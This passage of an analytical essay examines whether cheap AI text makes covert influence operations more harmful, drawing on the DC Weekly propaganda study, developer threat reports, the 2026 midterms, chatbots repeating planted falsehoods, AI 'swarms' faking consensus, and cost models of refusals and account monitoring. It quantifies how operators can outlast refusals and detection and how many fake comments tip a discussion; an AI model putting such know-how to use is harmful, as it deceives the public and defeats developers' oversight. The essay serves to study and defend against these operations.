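The election results that Tadepalli offers as evidence are less convincing than this explanation. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of it, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion would have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. But advertisements that ran before the final polls would have moved the polls as well as the votes. At $100 per persuaded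 person, the Republicans' extra spending would also have gained them only about 1.5 million supporters in an electorate of more than 100 million, an effect that a four-point polling error could easily hide. And these were ordinary advertisements that AI had made cheaper to produce, so if they failed, we would learn little about conversations with chatbots.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes, which suggests that the effects are more than polite answers to a survey. The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. In an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a chatbot favouring Donald Trump moved almost four points towards him, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3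 points the other way. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that this was seldom enough to change how anyone planned to vote, though the effect could matter where people are undecided. A price per persuaded person based on a question about college tuition will therefore be far too low for a presidential race.

Laboratory effects might not carry over because a conversation changes fewer minds outside a study, or because few people ever have the conversation. There is good evidence that few people do. Only about 1.2% of the Meta users who saw an offer of money started a conversation, 1.7% of voters replied to the texts, and eight weeks with a covertly political chatbot changed very little. Whether a conversation changes fewer minds outside a study remains largely unmeasured, because nobody has recruited strangers as a campaign would, let a chatbot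 argue with them, and then compared their views some weeks later with those of similar people it left alone. If conversations are rare but persuasive, the public's protection depends on people's habits, and it will weaken as more people take political questions to an AI.

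## What influence operations have done with cheap text

If the cost of writing used to protect the public, there should be more influence operations since language models became cheap, or they should produce more text, more persuasive text or larger effects. The amount of text is the easiest of these to check, because researchers saved nearly everything published by one Russian-linked website, which was already running when it adopted a language model.

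### A propaganda site before and after

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet with invented journalists. Most of its articles were ordinary political news, which made the site look genuine. The operators placed more than a dozen false stories among them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one story's claim that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

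Until September 2023 the site copied its news word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. From 20 September it published rewritten versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles still contained notes from the model, one of which named GPT-3 as the writer. The notes also showed that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO and American politicians, and had used a model to score possible source stories for importance.

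Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain. The researchers cannot rule out that the operators made another change at the same time, such as adding staff.

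The site had been stealing its text and paid almost nothing for it, so savings on writers' wages do not explain the extra output. The model made the text look original, so a search for a copied sentence found nothing. It also gave each story the slant the operators wanted, so they no longer had to steal from outlets that already shared that slant. Musser's calculation does not include the value of either benefit.

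Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They sorted the words of each article into 28 topics and calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the article spread across them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase, though they describe it as almost double. This measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site that ran one single-topic story on each of 28 subjects would score close to zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

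The stories did shift toward guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and its average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The researchers do not know whether the operators intended the shift.

To test quality, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They surveyed 880 Americans, who read some of these articles and rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible with either set. GPT-3 had therefore roughly matched text that people wrote for established outlets, which puts *m*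 close to 1 in the formula *m*/(1 − *s*).

The study did not count readers, and publishing more than twice as much ordinary news does not mean the audience doubled. The yacht story, which did draw an audience, was one of the fabrications that the ordinary news was published to support. Cheap text may have mattered more by lowering the cost of starting again after being exposed. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months the same operators were running several near-identical sites named after other American cities.

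### Are there more operations?

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This does not show that operations have become more common, because the count includes only those that OpenAI caught using ChatGPT. It would grow as existing operators adopted ChatGPT, even if nobody started a new operation.

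Operations by people who could not have afforded one before would be better evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a possible case. Users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay generated material defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. They wrote in Argentine Spanish, ran Facebook pages that imitated local news outlets and commented on their own articles. The work in Pakistan involved a for-hire operator with instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

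One man's criminal case is a narrow cause for an operation in several countries, and cheap writing should attract customers with such causes. Still, the campaign might have gone ahead without AI, since people could hire commenters long before language models existed. OpenAI does not report what the campaign cost.

The largest operation in the same publication still employs many people. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and Chinese open-weight models that the teams ran themselves. AI had evidently not replaced these workers. A government that wants to harass its critics on scores of platforms needs people to coordinate the work.

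OpenAI learned of this effort because one user asked for help with paperwork. The posts its investigators found did not appear to come from its models. Wack and colleagues dated DC Weekly's switch partly from notes the operators had forgotten to delete. The known operations may therefore be the careless ones. A more careful team could run an open-weight model, check the drafts and never appear in a developer's threat report.

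### The work operators gave the models

Influence operations have used much of their AI-written text for office work. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles in the foreign press. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

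The Russian operators' main asset was a fake think tank whose employees in Latin America did original research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators discussed pay, hiring and firing in their internal reports (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A language model could have written the think tank's publications for a few dollars. The operators paid people anyway, perhaps because a real researcher can interview a real expert and a reader can check that both exist.

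Anthropic has found Russian and Iranian users building networks of fake profiles and news sites with its model Claude. In September 2026 the company said it had closed accounts that produced material for Russian state media, including false claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 election. Drozdiak (2026) reports both cases in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*.

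No single company sees a whole operation. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian user writing about African politics, and removed the Facebook pages that carried the material. The user also asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Google's Gemini model.

The Iranian operation is the clearest case of better writing helping an operator. Its operators invented seven journalists, polished long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails pitching the articles to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Not every placement depended on the quality of the writing, though, since one of the outlets was the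 community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without staff review.

Other operators had access to good models and still published bad English. Russian users promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light, probably because of machine translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that ChatGPT wrote the posts advertising the institute's website but not the articles on it. Investigators checked 36 of those articles and traced 34 to other websites. Copying articles is still cheaper than generating them, and it gives the website the work of real scholars.

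### How far the material travelled

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays where it started, to 6. A 3 means the material reached several communities on several platforms, and a 4 means mainstream media picked it up. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five operations OpenAI reported, in May 2024, scored above 2. Scores for the 2026 cases vary much more.

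| Operation, and when OpenAI reported it | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on US data centres, June | Social media posts | No meaningful spread | 1 |
| Iranian comments, October | Batches of comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Burke Institute, August | Posts promoting a website | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
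| Rybar, a Russian network, February | Posts and comments | Some accounts with tens or hundreds of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Defence of Rudnev, February | Short articles and comments | Single-digit reactions; some regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian articles on Africa, February | Articles and posts | One Facebook page with 3,000 followers; African news sites | Low 4 |
| Iranian articles, October | Editing articles, writing to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
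| Russian front in Latin America, October | Reports to superiors | Peruvian and Polish press; a European politician | 5 |

The scale scores operations by the channels their material reached. It doesn't measure how many people saw the material or believed it. Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, scored below a campaign whose Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, because a few regional news sites printed that campaign's articles. A rise from 2 to 5 in two years might mean that operations have become more effective, or that OpenAI's investigators have become better at recognising elaborate ones.

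The Rybar case comes close to an experiment on how delivery affects reach. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Both cost the same to produce, but the first got over 2,600 times as many views. The tweets were not identical and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

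Rybar's plans support the same conclusion. A user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for political interference in Africa. The most ambitious proposal included local agents and large events, and had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At the prices worked out earlier, ten million unreviewed posts would cost about $14,000, just over 2% of that amount. OpenAI found no sign that the activity on the ground took place.

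Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and investigated the 2024 operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution. AI video has not solved it either. OpenAI (2025) reported that Stop News, a Russian operation, put an AI newsreader on YouTube and averaged about 5,100 views a video, while its main X account had 172 followers.

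Operators can avoid the cost of building an audience by planting articles in outlets that already have one. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. Production and delivery costs are hard to separate in these cases, because a well-written article can win a place that the operator would otherwise have to buy. Chinese operators had also planted articles in Latin American outlets by early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The fake journalists of Inside Syria Media Center used the same method before AI-written text.

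The operation that scored 5 got that rating because of an email its operators claimed to have sent to schools in Lima in the name of a regional education authority. The email asked the schools to hold events on Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, who led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The email worked because the schools believed the sender, and a clerk could have written it in minutes without AI.

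Bot Mutiny notes OpenAI's warning that these operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Staff who report to a distant superior have good reason to do this. The companies also have their own interests, since a report of a failed operation shows that a developer's monitoring works, and the Chinese campaign against data centres attacked a business on which OpenAI depends. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) was nevertheless restrained about that campaign. It acknowledged that the campaign exploited existing concerns and found no evidence that it spread.

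Outsiders can't check how many operations the company missed, but they can check some of the evidence. For example, the Burke Institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

Low engagement is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. The Chinese teams tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, with almost no success. Their YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the teams reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. But they also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident on X, and X had restricted the dissident's account by November 2025. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.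 If they did, the operation limited a critic's speech without persuading any readers.

### The 2026 midterms

Russia, China and Iran were all trying to influence American voters before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was the most aggressive and concentrated on discrediting lawmakers who supported Ukraine. China was interested in particular races that mattered to its relations with the United States, while Iran tried to weaken trust in the electoral system. All three had used AI tools to plan or produce propaganda elsewhere. In mid-October it was unclear whether they had used AI-planned campaigns to target the midterms.

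Fewer officials were looking for foreign influence operations than in earlier elections. The Trump administration had dismantled two federal units that tracked them, arguing that the units curtailed free speech. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. A short list of detected operations is therefore poor evidence that few took place.

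The best-documented case began on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas. A video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It had more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The group had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

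We don't know whether the video lost Talarico votes. If it was as persuasive as Chen and colleagues' lowest estimate for a campaign advertisement, 0.05 percentage points per showing, 850,000 exposures would have changed about 425 minds, many of them outside Texas. A personal accusation might do far more damage than an advertisement about tuition fees, or less if most viewers already disliked the candidate or recognised the video as fake.

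### Publishing for chatbots

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several chatbots about it. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the matter.

Chatbots can make this mistake because many of them search the web before answering. When a rumour is new, reliable outlets have not yet reported on it, and the only pages on the subject may be those that spread it. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. Search engines had the same weakness in the last decade, when they returned Russian propaganda on subjects that few other sources covered. But a search engine lists pages for the reader to judge, while a chatbot turns them into an answer under the name of a company such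 as Google or Microsoft.

It is unclear whether Storm-1516 intended this. Other Russian operators deliberately targeted chatbots, according to research by CASM Technology that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026. Drozdiak reports that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. That rate, about one in six, applies to the researchers' questions, and ordinary users may seldom ask anything similar.

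This route lowers an operator's delivery costs as well as production costs. The operator needs no advertising or followers, because the reader brings a question to the chatbot and the chatbot finds the material. At GPT-6 Luna's price, generating ten thousand 600-word articles would cost about $5. When people wrote such articles, writing would have been most of the expense, so *s* would have been close to 1. If text were free, the cost of hosting and maintaining websites would limit the operation. In the Talarico case, however, one video and the posts about it were apparently enough, without a large volume of material.

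The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots carry propaganda to a much broader audience than a social media post could. It doesn't say how many people received the false answer, and there may not have been many. If, for illustration, 1% of the video's viewers asked a chatbot about it and one in six of those got the false version, that would be about 1,400 people, compared with the 850,000 who saw the video.

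Those 1,400 people could still matter, though they are few. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true has, in Zaller's terms, received the message but not yet accepted it. A false answer would reach them just when an accurate one would have done the most good. No experiment has measured how many doubters such an answer convinces.

The opportunity shrinks once newspapers publish a rebuttal that chatbots can read. For copyright reasons, many mainstream outlets block AI companies from collecting their articles, while propaganda sites have a strong incentive to allow it. About half of American adults now use chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations article urges AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do.

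## Whether cheaper persuasion means more harm

The fourth premise is that more or better persuasion by covert actors means more harm. That depends on the kind of harm, because an operation can damage public life without persuading anyone.

| Harm | What happens | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Changed votes or beliefs | People support something they would otherwise have opposed | Volume and persuasive effect together |
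| False impressions of opinion | People misjudge what most others think | Volume, if the voices seem independent |
| Crowding out | Real people's messages go unread or lose credibility | Volume |
| General distrust | People stop believing genuine sources | Neither; publicity about fakes is enough |
| Concentrated power | Whoever controls the best tools wins more often | A lead over rivals in volume or persuasive effect |

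Changed votes are the easiest to calculate. The number of people who change their minds equals the number of exposures times the persuasive effect of each, so doubling either one doubles the total. But the harm does not rise as smoothly, because a net gain of 5,000 votes decides an election with a margin of 4,000 but not one with a margin of 50,000.

Changing someone's mind is not always harmful. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Cheaper persuasion makes it easier both to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and to spread it. AIhub reports that chatbots have reduced such belief, even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite that work and an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

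### Making a minority look like a majority

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI will let operators fake a consensus. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated the same message. A swarm could join several communities that rarely talk to each other and make one view seem popular in all of them. Readers would then move towards the view they thought most people held.

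The number of fake comments this requires is easy to work out. Suppose a discussion has *R* real comments and a share *r* of them support the operator's view. Adding *F* fake comments brings support up to half when *rR* + *F* = (*R* + *F*)/2, which gives

*F* = *R*(1 − 2*r*)

If 30 of 100 real comments are supportive, adding 40 fake supportive comments produces an even split. The fakes don't each have to be persuasive, as long as they look as if different people wrote them. At Musser's estimate of 44 cents a post, people could write those 40 for less than $18, so the cost of writing was never high enough to protect an individual discussion. Doing the same in 10,000 discussions takes 400,000 comments, which would cost $176,000 by hand and about $560 with an unattended model, plus the cost of the accounts.

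Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms reward coordinated messages. They cite evidence for parts of the argument, including the finding that AI-written propaganda on DC Weekly was as credible as the site's earlier propaganda. But the main text cites no study for the crucial step, that people follow the apparent opinion of their peers more than evidence. They also treat the Internet Research Agency's lack of measurable effect as a sign of limits that AI could remove. The agency's tweets mostly reached people who already agreed with them, so an AI swarm would have to be better at finding undecided readers as well as larger, and Schroeder and colleagues expect it would be both.

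*Science by social media*, an older experiment, provides some of the missing evidence. A representative sample of Americans read a blog post that either endorsed or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten comments under ten invented names, all endorsing the science or all rejecting it. The researchers concluded that readers' sense of what other people thought helped to explain their own attitudes to climate change. This kind of analysis cannot fully prove that the first caused the second, but it suggests that ten comments may be enough to influence readers' attitudes.

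People seem to resist messages they think come from machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants looked back at nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt what the partner had expressed. They were less willing when they suspected an AI and more willing when what the partner expressed was close to the group's norm. If this carries over to politics, a swarm of AI accounts would have to pass as human before it could benefit from people's tendency to conform.

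Simulations can't yet settle whether cheaper persuasion means more harm. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents. Three members of the team had also worked on the swarms paper. The researchers chose the rule for how far each exposure moves a simulated person, and they state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Language models are also poor stand-ins for the public. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with models given the same background details and the same three messages, on subjects such as universal basic income. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still listed perceived consensus among the effects researchers need to test.

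### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the air-quality agency for much of Southern California voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters to officials. A typical item on the board's agenda gets at most five comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

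It is unclear how many of these emails were fake. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything. Even if those five were typical, which is doubtful, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people to get the messages, which means many of the emails may be genuine.

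People inside the agency told reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Two more votes in favour would have passed the rules. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban on gas appliances, and by the campaign's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

The emails did not need to contain good arguments, because officials treat the number of letters as a measure of how strongly residents feel. That measure works only if each letter takes some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that public comment relies on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". Once that effort falls to zero, officials learn little from the count, and residents who wrote their own letters lose influence too. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group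 that supported the rules, expects all comments to become less credible as AI-written ones multiply.

Flooding could also change who gets heard online. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that readers and ranking algorithms may come to rely on follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary people. They also warn of swarms that harass journalists or dissidents until they withdraw from public life.

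*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared users who interacted with probable bots during a debate about Extinction Rebellion's climate protests with similar users who did not. After contact with bots, neutral users and supporters of the protests posted more negatively, while the tone of opponents' posts did not change. Contact with bots did not drive users out of the debate.

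### Distrust without persuasion

*AI-driven disinformation* describes the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist. Genuine grassroots campaigns face the same suspicion. The paper cites a 2024 survey by UNESCO and the polling firm Ipsos in which most internet users felt unable to tell whether what they saw on social media was real.

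*Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that social media users may reject accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. A few well-publicised fakes can therefore give people an excuse to ignore many real opponents.

This harm depends more on publicity than on the amount or quality of propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may even welcome exposure. Cheap text still contributes, because a claim that 10,000 accounts are fake sounds more plausible when people know that a computer could run them.

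In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers loss of trust a greater danger than lost votes. Simon thinks much of that loss could come from governments, parties and news organisations using AI carelessly, sometimes with good intentions. If so, stopping covert operators would not solve much of the problem. Simon's evidence is that people in many countries expect AI to make these institutions worse. That expectation is a reason to worry about trust, but it does not show that AI has already reduced it.

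### A ruler who can buy a majority

Cheaper persuasion could also change what powerful people want the public to think. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite, such as a ruling party, that can shift public opinion at a cost. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers. It gains *H* if it enacts that policy, but it needs the support of at least half the public. The cost of moving opinion by *x* rises ever more steeply as *x* grows, because a small group is easier to win over than a whole society.

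Suppose the cost is *kx*², so that a smaller *k* means cheaper persuasion, and let *H* = 1. An elite with no future to consider buys just enough support to reach one half, provided the cost is no more than 1. It will therefore move opinion by at most

*x* = 1/√*k*

If *k* = 25, the limit is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. When the majority disagrees with the elite, the elite acts only if support for the policy is between 30% and 70%. If *k* = 4, the limit is 50 points, and the elite can afford to overturn even unanimous opposition.

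An elite that thinks ahead has a reason to keep the public divided, even when the majority agrees with it, as insurance against a change in its own preferences. Suppose *k* = 25 and 65% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy tomorrow. Changing sides would then mean moving opinion by 15 points, which costs 25 × 0.15², or 0.56, so the expected cost is 0.28. If the elite instead spends 0.06 today to reduce support to 60%, tomorrow's expected cost falls to 0.125, and the total is about 0.19.

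Cheaper persuasion makes this insurance worth buying in more situations. If support starts at 80% and *k* = 25, changing sides tomorrow would cost 2.25, which is more than the policy is worth, so the elite leaves opinion alone. If *k* = 4, the elite reduces support to 70%.

Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion makes each step larger. The proof lowers the cost of moving opinion today but holds the value of tomorrow's position fixed, even though tomorrow's moves would also become cheaper. In the two-period examples here, the elite moves a third of the way towards an even split whether *k* is 25 or 4. Kunievsky's numerical solutions over a longer period, however, show faster movement towards an even split as costs fall.

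Suppose that a rival elite takes power tomorrow and always wants the opposite of what today's ruler wants. With *k* = 25 and support at 65%, the rival will pay to overturn the majority whenever it needs to, so today's ruler will never get its way tomorrow. At 70%, overturning the majority is no longer worth the rival's money. Today's ruler therefore spends 0.06 to raise support from 65% to 70%, which gives it an even chance of getting its way tomorrow. Without a rival, it would have lowered support from 65% to 60%.

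Kunievsky calls the 70% position a "semi-lock". It exists only while persuasion is fairly expensive. Once *k* drops below 4, either side can overturn any majority the other holds. In Kunievsky's long-run calculations with two elites, public opinion then converges on an even split.

The model measures polarisation by how evenly the public is divided, so a mild disagreement over parking fees counts as extreme polarisation if half the public is on each side. A consensus that a ruler has manufactured to shut out the opposition counts as cohesion, although it may well be the worse outcome. Kunievsky leaves such harms to society out of the model and does not specify whether the elite has good or bad intentions.

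The insurance argument also holds only if opinion stays where the elite moves it. In the British experiments, most of the effect of talking to an AI had faded within five to ten months. If opinion reverts without further intervention, a ruler gets little future benefit from dividing the public. The model is also a poor description of a foreign operator that does not set policy. Cheaper persuasion could strengthen the incentive the model describes, but Kunievsky offers no data on whether any government has acted on it.

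### When every side can persuade

If all sides get the same cheap tools, their efforts might cancel out. Chatbots have moved voters towards either candidate in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that lawful American campaigns are testing them in text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

Wide access might even help whoever is right. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* explains the essayist Scott Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which in ideal conditions favours the side with the truth. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) gives an example of AI persuasion doing good. Participants judged statements on topics such as inflation and immigration, saw a few other people's answers and reasons, and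 could then revise their own answers. A bot that gave the correct answer, with reasons adapted to the reader, could make the group more accurate. But the researchers had designed the bot to be right. In the British experiments, participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, which is far from Alexander's ideal conditions.

Equal prices also do not produce equal results. Suppose one campaign spends $3 million and its opponent $2 million, and each pays $100 per persuaded person. They gain 30,000 and 20,000 supporters, leaving the richer side 10,000 ahead. If the price falls to $50, its lead doubles to 20,000. The effects of cheaper persuasion cancel out only if the two sides spend about the same, or if both run out of people to persuade.

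The sides may not have the same tools either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that political contests could "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems". At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used for training, a model trained with a hundred times as much would give its side 3.2 extra points, or 32,000 more people per million conversations. Training a model specifically to persuade can matter more than computing power, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think privileged access to such training could further concentrate power. But it also works on small models, so a group with modest hardware could keep up if it had the data.

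On some issues only one side is organised. The makers of gas furnaces knew what the Californian rules would cost them, but the 2,500 people whose deaths the rules would have prevented could not organise, because nobody knows who they are. Environmental groups did campaign for the rules, but a planning dispute or one man's criminal case may attract no opposing campaign.

Covert persuasion is harder to answer than an advertisement, because opponents can't rebut private conversations they never see or expose a hundred fake residents they believe are real. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, because honest groups can't use deception or impersonation and platforms often reward outrage. Honesty may be only a small disadvantage in an argument, but it stops a group with 50 members from posing as 5,000 people.

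Opposing campaigns can do harm even when their effects on votes cancel out. If each side runs 10,000 fake accounts, the election result may be unchanged, but the 20,000 accounts together give the public more reason to distrust what it reads. An official who receives 20,000 generated letters from each side learns nothing from them about what residents want.

Opposing campaigns may also divide people without changing the result. According to Stanford University, Robb Willer found that AI messages reinforced people's existing beliefs. He does not expect such small effects to destabilise society, but thinks they could increase polarisation if operators flooded social media with divisive material.

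### Cost as an unfair safeguard

A high price keeps out people without money, whether or not they are honest. The Internet Research Agency's backer could easily pay for its American unit, but a tenants' association with a truthful complaint could not have paid for anything similar. Relying on the expense of writing to protect the public therefore shuts out many small groups that have done nothing wrong, while the rich can still pay to persuade.

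Easier participation has benefits. Kelly Hickler, who works on community engagement for the American Planning Association, told Planning Magazine that online comments let officials hear from people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency to take part in public life, as long as users disclose the tools and do not impersonate anyone. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign against the Californian rules, similarly defended it as a way to make it easy for residents to contact the board.

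The most capable systems may still serve rich organisations, which can pay to recruit listeners and to collect the conversations needed to train a small model to persuade. A small group can now afford the text, but it may not be able to afford either of these.

Cheap writing may also take away an advantage poorer groups had. A union or neighbourhood association with thousands of committed members could get them to write thousands of different letters, which a company with few supporters found hard to imitate. The company can now hire a firm to produce such letters, and officials cannot easily tell them from the members' own.

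## Whether restricting access to AI models is justified

Access restrictions are meant to restore some of the expense that AI has removed from influence operations. They also raise costs for honest users, so whether they are justified depends on how much they cost covert operators compared with everyone else. The main kinds of restriction affect different parts of an operator's budget.

| Restriction | How it works | What it costs an operator |
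|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Nobody outside the developer can use it | Waiting for an equivalent, or paying to train one |
| Staged release | The strongest version comes out last | A delay, which was nine months for GPT-2 |
| Identity checks | Users must prove who they are | A false or borrowed identity for each account |
| Banned uses | The developer's terms forbid certain work | Nothing, unless the developer enforces them |
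| Refusals | The model declines certain requests | Wasted requests and time spent rewording them |
| Monitoring with account closure | The developer looks for misuse and cuts off the user | A new account after each detection |
| Legal duties | Developers or users face penalties | Legal risk, if a court can reach the operator |

Refusals have to be very frequent to remove the model's cost advantage. In the earlier example, a post that a model drafts and a person reviews costs 13 cents, compared with 44 cents for one written by hand. If the model refused half of all requests, and each refusal wasted as much time as a bad draft, the cost would double to 26 cents. The model would have to refuse about 70% of requests before human writers became cheaper. An unattended system can resubmit a refused request for a small fraction of a cent.

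A model also has access to the request but not to what happens to the text afterwards. Someone running an influence operation can ask for a post praising a mayor, to be published under the names of forty invented residents, in the same words as a real resident who will sign it as part of ordinary politics.

### What monitoring adds to the bill

Musser treats monitoring as a fine that an operator pays again and again. Each draft carries a small chance, λ, that the developer will notice the operator and close the account. Someone then has to set up a new one, which costs *P* in wages. Adding this to the earlier formula gives

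cost per reviewed post = (*w*/(α*L*) + *c* + λ*P*) ÷ *p*

Musser assumed that each closure would take between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, and admitted that this might favor the developers. At the midpoints of the time and wage ranges, *P* is $6.84. A detection rate of 0.1% per draft then adds just under a cent to the cost of a 13-cent post. A rate of 1% adds 9 cents, and a rate of about 3.4% adds 31 cents, which cancels the whole saving from using AI.

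Musser found the same pattern across thousands of combinations of assumptions. When the detection rate is below about 0.1%, monitoring costs operators little. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, it cancels the saving from using the model, and the operator goes back to human writers, so better detection has no further effect. For a model that produces usable text 75% of the time, the average break-even rate was 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%.

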